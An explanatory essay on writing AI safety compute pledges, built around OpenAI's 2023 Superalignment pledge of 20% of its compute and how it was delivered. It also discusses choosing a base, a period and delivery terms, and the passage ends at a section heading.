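# Writing Resource Pledges for AI Safety Research That Hold in Substance

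## What a resource pledge is and the parts it needs

A resource pledge is a public or contractual promise to give a stated amount of computing power, staff or money to safety research, meaning work that makes AI systems less likely to cause harm. The companies that build the most capable models are short of all three, and any chip or engineer they give to safety research could instead help build a stronger model or serve a paying customer. By making a pledge, a company decides part of this allocation in advance. In 2023, for example, OpenAI promised to give safety work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

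A company can keep a pledge exactly as worded and still leave its researchers short. Suppose a company announces that its safety team will get one million chip-hours next year, a chip-hour being one AI chip in use for one hour, whatever its model or age. The company delivers all one million. But the chips are two generations old, and on this team's work each does a quarter of what a current chip would do in the same hour. The team's jobs also have the lowest priority, so a product group that needs the chips can stop them midway, which engineers call preemption. After the restarts and the lost work, only 60% of the chip time produces anything the team keeps. In hours of undisturbed work on current chips, the team has received

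1,000,000 × 0.25 × 0.60 = 150,000,

or 15% of what a reader of the announcement probably pictured. Such a pledge is kept in letter only: the company has satisfied the wording, and the researchers have much less than the wording led people to expect.

Ordinary usage records may not show the gap. The University of Chicago's *Value Delivered*, a page of figures for one of the university's computing clusters, reports 810,100 chip-hours for the year to date and warns that the accounting software records that a job used a chip but not which model. The total therefore counts an hour on the oldest hardware the same as an hour on the newest.

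### Chips, clusters and one shared pool

Compute is the computing power used to train, run and study AI models. It comes from specialised chips, many of them graphics processing units (GPUs). Chip makers release a new generation every year or two, and newer chips do more arithmetic per hour and tend to have more memory. The largest models do not fit on a single chip, so companies connect thousands of chips with fast network links to form a cluster. Scheduling software assigns jobs to the chips. A researcher who wants to run an experiment submits a job and waits until enough chips are free.

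An hour on one chip can do as much computing as several hours on another, so adding up a company's compute requires a common unit. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest converting everything to hours of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. An hour converted this way is a weighted chip-hour.

A company typically runs most of its work on one pool of chips. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" for research, model development, customers and internal use. Anthropic wrote its own software to assign work to chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Compute was its largest operating expense in the second quarter of 2026, at $5.6 billion.

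Capability research, inference and safety research compete for the pool. Capability research aims to make models more able, and it includes both the long training runs that produce a new model and the many experiments that come before them. Inference is running a finished model, mostly to answer customers. According to press reports collected by Epoch AI, a research institute, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024. Epoch AI put Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion for research and development compute and about $2.7 billion for inference, a 60:40 split. Research has since taken a larger share. By Gan's reading of the filing, paying customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, and the rest went to research, model development, internal use and free users.

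Safety research gets a small part of this. Anthropic estimated that about 6% of its research compute went to safety in one week of July 2026, though Gan notes that the estimate rests on best-effort labels. Even a small share of such a large pool is a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, so 5% of OpenAI's pool would have been at least 0.5% of the world's supply.

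Like their colleagues, safety researchers need chips to run and train models. They run a model thousands of times to find out how often it deceives its users. They train versions of a model with and without a method that might make it more honest, to test whether the method works. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from a forecasting group, points out that some safety work needs a lot of compute in advance, for basic science, and some needs it continuously, for instance to monitor models while they run.

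Safety researchers also need access to the newest models, which chips alone do not provide. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the models of 2023 could not act as agents in any coherent way or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers could learn little from them about such dangers. He compares studying those dangers in the 2023 models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, and calls current models a gold mine by comparison. A safety team with plenty of chips but only last year's model has the same problem to a lesser degree.

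According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, Anthropic said that its safety research's share of compute does not show the whole effort, because such research usually takes less compute than training a frontier model. That seems right, and it is a reason for pledges to cover staff and money as well. It is also a convenient argument for a company whose share is low, and a reader can test it by asking the safety team how long its jobs wait for compute.

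### The eight parts

A complete pledge has eight parts. An absolute amount, such as a million chip-hours, needs no base. A percentage needs all eight.

| Part | What the company states | What happens if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Resource | Compute, staff, money, or a fixed mix of them | The company can pay in whichever is cheapest that year, for example in spare chips when the team needs engineers. |
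| Amount | A number of weighted chip-hours, full-time equivalents (the working time of one full-time person) or dollars, or a percentage | Any delivery above zero keeps the promise. |
| Base | The quantity of which the company takes a percentage, such as all the compute it uses in a quarter | The company can choose the smallest total that fits the words. |
| Period | A start, an end, and dates in between when part of the amount falls due | The company can leave delivery to the final months, when the models that the research concerned are already in use. |
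| Recipient | The team or outside body that decides how to use the resource | Managers elsewhere can spend it and book it to safety. |
| Permitted purpose | The kinds of work that count, and some that do not | The company can count existing or unrelated work by changing its name, which is called relabelling. |
| Quality of delivery | Chip generation, priority, waiting time, access to the newest models, experience of staff | The researchers can receive the full amount in a form they can hardly use. |
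| Proof with consequence | Who checks, from which records, and what the company owes after a miss | The public has only the company's word, and a miss costs nothing. |

The pledge of a million chip-hours in the opening example specified a resource, an amount, a period and a recipient, which is more than many public promises do. It didn't specify the quality of delivery, and all of the loss came from poor delivery. The company had also left out proof, so nobody outside it would have found out.

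The parts depend on one another. A fixed amount avoids disputes over the base but shrinks as a share of the budget as the company grows. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, so a sum equal to 10% of the 2025 budget would be just over 3% of the 2026 budget. A percentage keeps pace with growth, but the choice of base can halve its value. Proof also depends on records that a company may not keep. Anthropic plans and assesses its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", according to a filing that Gan quotes. A company that works this way has to start tracking the compute used for safety research before anyone can check whether it has kept a promise to give that research a share.

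Even a pledge with all eight parts may add nothing. If a company already gives 6% of its research compute to safety and promises 5%, it can pass every audit while cutting the safety team's share. Such a pledge lacks additionality, meaning that it adds no resources beyond what the company would have provided anyway. Nobody can observe what the company would have provided without the pledge, but the company can publish the level before the pledge next to the promised amount so that readers can judge.

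### Why people ask for inputs when they want results

The people who ask for these pledges want safer AI. They ask for chips and salaries, which are only a means to it, because nobody has a good way to measure safety itself. Published research is one obvious candidate for a measure. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, an analysis posted online, counted safety's share of what the companies publish and found a marked downward trend at Anthropic. Its author could not tell whether safety work had shrunk as a share of the company's research or the people building products had begun to publish more. A count of papers also doesn't show whether any of them made a model safer.

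Results also arrive late. The AI Futures Project argues that extreme risk has to be judged in advance, because an assessment after the fact is useless when a single failure is irreversible. A company that promised "no catastrophe" would be keeping its promise right up until a catastrophe happened.

Compute is much easier to count. A United Nations (2025) publication on verifying frontier AI lists the amount and allocation of compute among what inspectors could check now or in the near future. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes allocating compute as a way to steer AI toward safe and beneficial uses. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three figures the company thinks the public should see. It is also fairer to hold a company to chip-hours than to discoveries,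 because the company controls how many hours its safety team gets but not whether the team discovers anything. Research funders apply the same principle when they pay for a project without demanding a discovery.

The weakness is that good inputs do not guarantee good research. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model of a company dividing its compute, and its assumptions show how loose the connection could be. Half of what the company learns about safety needs no dedicated compute, since it comes from things like watching models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share. Starting from a 5% share, the speed of learning at a share *s* is then

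½ + ½ √(*s* / 5%),

relative to its starting value. Doubling the share to 10% gives ½ + ½ × 1.41, or about 1.21. Twice the compute buys a fifth more learning. These are assumptions rather than measurements, and the true returns could be better or worse.

How the company uses the compute also matters. In the same model, the chance of catastrophe starts at 75%, which Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. A constant safety share of 14.8%, taken from compute that would serve customers, lowers it to 58%. If safety gets 26% early on and 5% later, with the same total loss to customers, the chance falls to 52%, because knowledge gained early lowers the risk from then on. But if safety research is unproductive, carries over poorly to stronger models and also speeds up capability research, a fixed plan under the same limit on customers' losses leaves the chance of catastrophe at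 98%.

A quota can make research worse, because a team that has to use up its chip-hours may run a bigger experiment than the question needs. Money spent on experiments also buys fewer calculations than money spent on final training runs, because experiments keep chips less busy, as Epoch AI notes. A pledge of inputs can do little for a team with poor ideas, but it can keep a good team from failing for lack of chips.

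### Who has asked for what

According to Gan, Yoshua Bengio and co-authors called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The base for that share is the budget, so salaries count as well as chips, and "ethical use" is broad enough that it could include work on privacy.

More recent proposals focus on compute. In 2026 the AI Futures Project suggested that the US government require a minimum share for safety research, starting near 5% and perhaps rising to 25%. Larsen and Dean, writing for the same group in November, start with verified compute disclosure, in which companies regularly report how they used their compute and an independent auditor checks the reports. In their example, a company cuts capability research from 64% of its compute to 19% and raises other research from 4% to 11%, with most of the freed compute going to customers.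 The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, would shift resources only once automated AI research crossed a risk threshold. Those resources could go either to wider use of AI or to making that research safer.

Amodei's September 2026 essay is the most prominent statement on the subject from the head of an AI company, but it is vague about resources. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing risks, and describes a new commitment to admit outside evaluators as part of a push to "redouble efforts on our safety and alignment work". Of the eight parts of a pledge, that last phrase includes a purpose and, loosely, a recipient. It doesn't specify whether the effort consists of chips, people or money, how much there will be, or by when. Because the essay doesn't state the current amount, readers couldn't work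 out the new one even if "redouble" literally meant doubling.

Amodei mainly asks for time, arguing that if slower development gave researchers another year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk. The evaluators could matter more for resource pledges than the talk of effort does. They would have employee-level access and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, which would provide much of the proof a pledge needs once it sets an amount to check. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed with five principles for legislation: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improving AI, and pacing. They do not include a minimum share for safety research. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies accepted in September, does not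 include one either. The companies agreed to monitor their models and let independent auditors assess their controls, but as Gan points out, the accord sets no amount of compute for safety research.

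## OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% of its computing power

OpenAI did set an amount, three years before the accord. On July 5, 2023, it announced a research team called Superalignment and promised a fifth of its compute to the problem the team would work on. The problem was how to align superintelligence, meaning how to get a hypothetical AI much smarter than any human to do what people intend. OpenAI thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade, admitted it had no way to control it, and gave itself four years to find one. Ten months later it disbanded the team, and people who knew the team's work told reporters that the team had never received anything close to the promised compute. OpenAI told the US Senate that it was keeping the promise.

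### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI made the pledge twice in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). In the opening paragraph, it announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever, its cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, and said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it repeated the 20%, added "over the next four years", and said the compute was for working out how to align superintelligence. It also called the new team its "chief basic research bet" and said "we expect many teams to contribute".

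On its own, the opening paragraph suggested that the compute was for the new team. In the longer passage, OpenAI promised it for a problem that other teams could also work on. This difference hardly seemed to matter in July 2023, because the new team was the obvious place for the work.

The base was also easy to misread. "Secured to date" leaves out everything OpenAI would order later, and its supply was growing fast. The South China Morning Post reported that OpenAI was giving 20% of the compute "it has secured over the next four years", which sounds like it includes all future purchases. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Leike for the 80,000 Hours podcast a few weeks after the announcement, introduced the pledge as over 20% of OpenAI's computational resources, without a date. Leike then explained that the base was everything OpenAI had access to at that moment plus everything it had placed purchase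 orders for. That is a fixed quantity, though larger than the chips running in July 2023. OpenAI didn't mention purchase orders or give the number of chips in its announcement.

Leike had also discussed the pledge in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), another podcast interview. Asked why OpenAI chose 20%, he said that the number had to be large enough to show that the company was serious, but that people could have questioned whether OpenAI could realistically deliver a much larger share and still train frontier models. Filan also asked whether the share would stay at 20% as new compute came in. Leike said that it depended on how things went. The team might need much less, or it might "have to go back and ask for more".

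Leike told Wiblin that the pledge far more than tripled what OpenAI had been investing in alignment. OpenAI didn't give the earlier figure in its announcement, so nobody outside the company could check this. One of Wiblin's listeners had asked whether OpenAI was increasing its investment in capability research even faster, and Leike replied that the better comparison was with other investments in alignment.

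The research plan gave OpenAI a reason to deliver compute slowly at first. The team wanted to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, and then run it at a very large scale. Leike told Filan that he wanted this system mostly finished after three years, which would put the heaviest use of compute in the fourth. In the summer of 2023 the team had about 20 people, and by Leike's account it still had a lot of work to do on how to use the compute well. He told Wiblin that the team had nothing ready to simply run at scale. A sensible schedule could therefore start with a small share and rise steeply. This is the best defence of low early deliveries, and it comes from the team's own leader, but it doesn't explain why managers would refuse compute that the team asked for.

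Leike said OpenAI would have to tell the public if the team failed to solve the problem in four years. OpenAI's announcement did not say it would tell the public if the team failed to receive the promised compute. Leike also told Wiblin that nobody had forced OpenAI to make the commitment, and for the same reason nobody could enforce it.

### What the team received

The strongest evidence of a shortage is a statement Leike made under his own name. He resigned in May 2024, days after Sutskever left, and wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and was sometimes "struggling for compute", but he gave no figures. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, publicly thanked him and described an approach to safety that relied more on testing models in development. OpenAI told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding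 the team and moving them to other work.

Four days after Leike's resignation, Fortune published *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), which cited half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the Superalignment team's work. All of them said that the team never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team received its much smaller share through OpenAI's quarterly compute budgeting, like any other group. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for "flex" compute, meaning extra chips for new projects, but managers routinely turned down the team's requests. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

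The team did publish some research, including experiments released in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. According to one source, the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

One source told Kahn that there was no clear method for calculating the 20%. The team didn't know whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. Without a schedule, it couldn't show in any given quarter that it had received less than it was due.

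The sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five said access got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board, including Sutskever, voted to fire Altman and the company then rehired him. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its compute. Another source said the shortage existed from the start. If that is right, OpenAI probably never budgeted for the pledge. If the five are right, delivery depended on one executive's standing in the company. A written schedule for delivering the compute would have helped in either case.

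In April 2026, the New Yorker reporters Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz cited four people who had worked on the team or closely with it, and who put its actual resources at between 1% and 2% of the company's compute, according to a passage the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *OpenAI #16*. A researcher on the team added that most of this compute was "on the oldest cluster with the worst chips", so even that figure overstates how much computing the team could do. The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money. OpenAI disputes this. In the quoted passage, its denial follows the sentence about hardware, and it doesn't respond separately to the 1% to 2% figure.

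Farrow and Marantz also reported that Leike complained to Murati, who told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. This is hard to reconcile with Leike's 2023 description of 20% as a number chosen partly because OpenAI could accept it. The quoted passage doesn't make clear who described the conversation, so this account is weaker evidence than Leike's own remark to the reporters that the Superalignment effort "was a pretty effective retention tool". If he was right, OpenAI benefited from the announcement whether or not it delivered the computing power.

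Kahn's six sources and the New Yorker's four may well include some of the same people, since the team had only about 25 members at the end. The sources also had reasons to stay anonymous. Kahn's sources feared losing their jobs or their equity, and OpenAI's exit agreements at the time let it take back vested equity from former staff who criticised it. Altman said that he had not known about that provision and that OpenAI had never tried to use it. Still, the accounts agree with each other and with what Leike wrote under his own name, so the team very likely got far less than 20%.

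The figure of 1% to 2% is less certain. The passage gives it as a share of "the company's compute", without a date. OpenAI's total was growing, so 1% of its compute in 2024 would have been more than 1% of what it had in 2023, and the pledge also counted chips on order. One of the schedules described to Kahn would also have allowed OpenAI to deliver 1% or 2% in the early years.

### The Senate's question and OpenAI's reply

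Five US senators, led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, wrote to Altman on July 22, 2024, with twelve questions about safety and employment practices. They first asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety". If so, they asked what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage it was actually giving.

The question had two weaknesses. The senators left out "secured to date", so they described a larger promise than OpenAI had made. They also asked for the actual percentage only if the answer was no, so OpenAI could answer yes without giving a number.

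In a letter to the senators on July 31, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said that OpenAI would continue to uphold its promise, as NDTV (2024) reported. Kwon described the 20% as a share of the computing resources that OpenAI "had secured" and the period only as "multi-year". He wrote that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team. The passage didn't include the amount delivered so far. Altman repeated the claim on X the next day, but wrote of "at least 20% of the computing resources" without mentioning when OpenAI had secured them.

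OpenAI was right that it had not promised the compute to the Superalignment team alone. Its announcement mentioned many teams, and Leike told Wiblin in 2023, long before the dispute, that the compute was "not necessarily for this particular team". He imagined his researchers developing a method and another team, better at running things on a large scale, using much of the compute to run it.

But Kwon and Altman also changed the purpose from superintelligence alignment to safety in general, a change the announcement doesn't support. In it, OpenAI promised the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and described the new team's work as an addition to its existing work to make current models such as ChatGPT safer and to reduce misuse, bias and other risks.

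The change could affect a lot of compute. Leike told Filan that the work of aligning OpenAI's existing models had spread to many teams and probably involved more than a hundred people, perhaps hundreds, while his own team had about 20. Much of that work went into making ChatGPT a better product. If that work counts toward the pledge, OpenAI could have been delivering a good part of the 20% before it made the pledge, and it could meet the rest by relabelling ordinary product development. No public evidence shows that OpenAI counts this way, but Altman's wording would permit it.

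One outside critic at first called OpenAI's reply gaslighting. The critic argued that the announcement had presented the team and the compute together, and that as far as the critic knew, everyone, including people at OpenAI, had understood the compute to be for the team. The critic also thought Kwon's sentence about resources OpenAI "had secured" was close to the most misleading way to tell the senators that the pledge applied only to compute secured by July 2023.

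The critic later corrected the first charge after rereading the longer passage in the announcement. OpenAI had promised compute for superintelligence alignment, whichever team did the work. The corrected view seems the fairest reading of the evidence. Under it, preparing current models for release and near-term safety work still don't count toward the pledge. OpenAI also broke the spirit of the commitment by giving its main team for the problem neither the compute nor a plan for when it would come, even if the letter of the pledge required nothing before 2027.

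### The deadline in July 2027

The four years end in July 2027. If "over the next four years" only sets a deadline, OpenAI is not late yet, and no report about 2023 or 2024 can prove that it broke the pledge.

OpenAI could also catch up cheaply. Farrow and Marantz wrote that the promised compute was potentially worth more than a billion dollars. One billion would be 2% of the roughly $50 billion OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. But delivering the compute in spring 2027 would do little for the pledge's original purpose. OpenAI wanted to solve superintelligence alignment by that summer, and chips that arrived in the last few months would be too late for the experiments of the previous three years. The team it had formed to lead the work would also have been gone for three years.

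In August 2026, OpenAI said that new safety monitoring adds about 20% to its compute use (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). This figure is easy to confuse with the 2023 pledge, but it is operating overhead, and the pledge was for research. However, OpenAI could arguably count the monitoring toward the pledge under Altman's phrase "safety efforts across the entire company". It might then meet the pledge without running any more experiments on superintelligence alignment.

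OpenAI clearly specified two of the eight parts of a complete pledge, the resource and the percentage. It partly specified four others and left out the remaining two.

| Dispute | Missing part | What OpenAI's announcement included |
|---|---|---|
| Does the 20% grow with OpenAI's compute, and does it include chips on order? | Base | "Secured to date", with no number of chips and no mention of orders |
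| Did OpenAI owe a share every year, or could it leave most of the compute to the fourth? | Period | Four years, with no dates in between |
| Was the compute for the Superalignment team or for any team working on the problem? | Recipient | "This effort" in one place, "many teams" in another |
| Does work on making ChatGPT safer count? | Permitted purpose | Superintelligence alignment, with no list of what counts |
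| Could OpenAI deliver the compute on its oldest chips? | Quality of delivery | Nothing |
| Could managers refuse requests for chips while the team was far below 20%? | Quality of delivery | Nothing |
| How much has OpenAI delivered, and what does it owe if it falls short? | Proof with consequence | Nothing |

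## Setting the base and the period of a percentage

Much of the dispute over OpenAI's 20% pledge is about what the 20% was a share of and when it was due, both of which the company could have settled in a sentence. For a company growing as fast as OpenAI, the base and the deadline can matter more than the percentage.

### A fixed stock or a running share

Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute this year and triples that amount every year. Over four years it has 100, 300, 900 and 2,700 units, or 4,000 in total. It pledges 20% of its compute over those four years to safety research.

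If the promise is a running share, the lab gives 20% of whatever compute it has each year. If the promise is a fixed stock, the pledge is 20% of what the lab has in the first year, and the result depends on what "compute" means. If it means chips, the safety team keeps a fifth of the first year's chips and gets 20 units of computing from them every year. If it means the work that chips do, the lab owes 20 units in total and can spread them over four years as it likes.

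| Reading of "20% of our compute" | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of each year's capacity | 20 | 60 | 180 | 540 | 800 |
| 20% of the first year's capacity, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% of the first year's capacity, every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| The same 20 units, mostly at the end | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |

The largest total is 40 times the smallest. By the fourth year the lab does 20 units of computing in less than three days, so it could ignore the pledge until the last week and still keep it.

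Tripling every year is realistic, at least for the recent past. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, Friar (2026) put OpenAI's capacity at 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Newer chips do more computing per watt, so computing power grew even faster. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million two years later. A fifth of the 2023 figure would have been a little over 1% of the 2025 figure.

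Growth may slow, because no company can outgrow the world's supply of compute forever. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025 while OpenAI's roughly quadrupled. But the readings differ widely at any plausible growth rate. The largest total would be 15 times the smallest if the lab's capacity only doubled each year, and 85 times if it quadrupled.

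A company that wants the certainty of a fixed amount should promise a number of chip-hours. A percentage of an undisclosed stock of compute sounds like an ongoing share, and outsiders cannot check it.

### Compute owned, contracted or used

Owned chips are a poor base for a percentage pledge by a company that rents most of its hardware. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and its *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers. A pledge of a fifth of the chips that OpenAI or Anthropic owns could therefore amount to almost nothing.

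Contracts have the opposite problem. Anthropic disclosed commitments of $542 billion to $567 billion for future compute and infrastructure in its October 2026 prospectus, as Forlini reported. At the second-quarter rate, that is about 25 years of spending. Some of the capacity starts only between 2028 and 2031, so researchers couldn't use their share for years. Some may never arrive, since contracts can be cancelled. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, but either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice, according to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026).

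The word "secured" in OpenAI's pledge can cover far more compute than the chips in use. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) recalls a January 2025 commitment to "securing" 10 gigawatts in the United States by 2029. OpenAI had 0.6 gigawatts at the end of December 2024.

The best base is the compute available during the period, measured in chip-hours. This includes idle compute, which Larsen and Dean define as spare machines, downtime and new racks not yet in use. In their example, it makes up 7% of the total. Counting idle compute means the company owes safety research a share of it too, which gives the company a reason to use it.

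A lab inside a larger company also has to say whose compute it means, because 20% of Google DeepMind's compute is a very different amount from 20% of Google's. DeepMind uses part of Google's fleet, and outsiders can't see how Google divides its chips, so Epoch AI's estimate of DeepMind's compute at the end of 2025 ranges from 1.0 million to 2.5 million H100 equivalents.

### All compute or research compute

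There is a reasonable case for basing the percentage on research compute alone. Capability research creates much of the danger, so safety research should keep pace with it, and a company that doubles its customers doesn't necessarily double the number of open safety questions.

However, the share of compute that goes to research changes. By estimates Gan cites, OpenAI put about three quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025. A pledge of 20% of research compute would therefore have equaled about 15% of all compute in 2024 and about 10% in 2025, with no change in the wording. A company would also owe less whenever it moved chips from research to serving customers, even if its safety team had more to do.

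Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool", which is a good reason to base the percentage on all of it. In a fungible pool, the same chip can answer customers' questions in the morning and run a safety experiment in the afternoon, so "research compute" is whatever managers assigned to research that week. Anthropic also warns investors that it may end up with leased or dedicated infrastructure that suits its needs badly, so the pool is less fungible than the phrase suggests. Still, a company that presents its compute to investors as one pool has little basis for objecting to a pledge that treats it that way.

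The same amount of compute is a lower percentage of a company's total compute than of its research compute. If research uses 60% to 70% of the total, 6% of research compute is about 4% of total compute, so readers need to convert pledges to the same base before comparing them.

### How a company can shrink the base

The table starts from Larsen and Dean's example company, which puts 64% of its compute into capability research and 4% into other research. The last three steps use invented amounts, and the same work gets done in all three.

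| What the company does | Base | 20% of the base |
|---|---|---|
| Counts all compute, including idle chips | 100 | 20 |
| Leaves out idle chips | 93 | 18.6 |
| Counts only research | 68 | 13.6 |
| Pays a partner to generate training data, which took 30 units | 38 | 7.6 |
| Moves 10 units of research to a subsidiary | 28 | 5.6 |
| Calls 8 units of research "product development" | 20 | 4 |

The safety team ends up with a fifth of what it would have had. The AI Futures Project worries about the partner step, in which an outside company could use a lab's model to generate training data and send the data back. Larsen and Dean name outside compute and misclassified research among the loopholes that worry them most, partly because both can arise without any intent to deceive. They want each company's reports to state explicitly that the company is not using these loopholes.

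Ordinary business arrangements also make it unclear which compute belongs in the base. Anthropic has begun leasing data centres that partners will build and manage, so a base of "data centres we operate" would exclude them. SpaceX trains its own models and also rents chips to Anthropic, so both companies, or neither, could count those chips. The clean rule is to count each chip-hour toward the company whose work the chip is doing.

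Pledges of money have the same weakness. When a customer buys $1 of AI use through a cloud partner, Anthropic books the whole dollar as revenue and OpenAI books only its share of about 20 cents, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. A pledge of 1% of revenue would therefore commit Anthropic to give five times as much as OpenAI on the same sale.

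Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition of capability work that holds up even when companies "adjust or reframe their activities" to escape it. They note that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does. They reject it for their own purpose because it would leave companies no room for safety work. It suits the base of a pledge very well, though, because renaming a job doesn't remove it from a base that includes everything.

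### Yearly, quarterly or cumulative

Cumulative measurement compares the total compute the lab has given since the start with the total it has used. This is the weakest option for a growing company. In the example, the lab uses 2,700 of the 4,000 units in the fourth year. It could give nothing for three years, then give 800 units in the fourth, about 30% of that year's compute, and meet a cumulative 20% pledge in full. Yearly measurement allows a shorter delay, since the lab could give most of the compute in December. A quarterly minimum limits the wait to three months.

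The base has to cover the same months as the delivery. If a lab's capacity triples smoothly over a year, its average for the year is about 1.8 times the January level, so 20% of January's capacity is only 11% of the year's average. Year-end figures overstate the average. OpenAI ended 2025 with 1.9 gigawatts, but if its capacity grew smoothly, it averaged about 1.1 gigawatts over the year.

Larsen and Dean suggest publishing every two weeks how compute was used. That is a good interval for reports, but it is too short a period for a minimum percentage, because a team's experiments may need few chips one week and thousands the next.

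### Why early compute may be worth more

Gan's model is the most detailed argument for delivering safety compute early. It covers the 18 months from when AI fully automates coding to when AI outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. Compute doubles every six months. At the start, 50% of it goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. If nothing changes, there is a 75% chance of catastrophe, defined as a permanent loss of control over AI. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from the AI Futures Project and assumed the compute split, so the results follow from those judgments and are not a forecast.

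Safety research in the model builds a stock of knowledge, *S*, which multiplies the risk in every later month by

e<sup>−*S*</sup>.

At a 5% share, *S* grows by about 0.086 a month. At a constant 14.77%, it grows 36% faster, so the same danger carries 17% less risk after six months and 43% less after 18. This reduces the chance of catastrophe to 58%.

Customers pay for this. Their share of compute falls from 45% to 35.23%, and because Gan assumes that the value of the service grows with the square root of compute, they lose

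1 − √(35.23 / 45) ≈ 11.5%

of its value over the 18 months. The plan that starts near 26% and later drops to 5%, for a 52% chance of catastrophe, costs customers the same. By Gan's equations, its switch comes after about 12 months, and it uses about 5% less compute in total than the constant share. A plan with twelve steps, starting with more than a third of all compute, gets to 51%.

Early compute does better because the knowledge it produces has longer to lower the risk, and because a percentage point of compute costs the company less when it has fewer chips and weaker models to sell.

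In the model, a company loses little by committing to a share before it knows how well safety research works. Gan compared a constant share chosen in advance with the best constant share for each of ten versions of how safety research might work, and the share chosen in advance did worse by at most 0.15 percentage points. The exception is safety research that also speeds up capability research, where choosing in advance can do worse by up to 5.9 points.

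Gan also asks who should give up the compute. Taking it from capability research becomes the better choice once that research uses more than about 64% of the total. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 suggest that it is above that threshold, since at least 73% of its compute spending went to something other than paying customers, but that figure includes free users and internal use.

The weakest assumption behind the timing result is that a month of safety work is equally productive at every stage. The AI Futures Project argues that time late in the period is much more valuable, because the risk is higher and smarter AIs can help with alignment. Their argument is about slowing development, but it applies to safety compute too. In Gan's model, productivity gains could overturn the case for an early start only if safety research became more than three times as productive over the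 period. That could well happen if AI systems do most of the research. The model is therefore a better argument against leaving delivery to the end than for spending a third of all compute at the beginning. Requiring the same minimum in every quarter is a sensible compromise.

### Carrying amounts forward and delivering early

A quarterly minimum needs some slack, since a new team may not be ready to use a fifth of the company's chips. The pledge can let the team carry a small part of one quarter's share into the next, but when the lab's compute is growing, the team gets more if that part is measured in percentage points than in units of compute. Suppose the lab has 1,000 units in one quarter and 1,316 in the next, a rate that triples compute in a year, and the team takes 18% instead of 20% in the first. Carrying over the missing 20 units would give the team an extra 1.5% of the next quarter's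 compute, while carrying over two percentage points would give it an extra 26 units.

Credit for early delivery should instead be measured in chip-hours. In the example, the lab gives up 10 units by delivering ten extra percentage points in the first year. If it could then subtract ten points in the fourth year, it would keep 270 units.

Only the safety team should be able to postpone anything. Otherwise a manager could turn down the team's request for chips and record the refusal as a deferral.

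### Minimums that rise with capability

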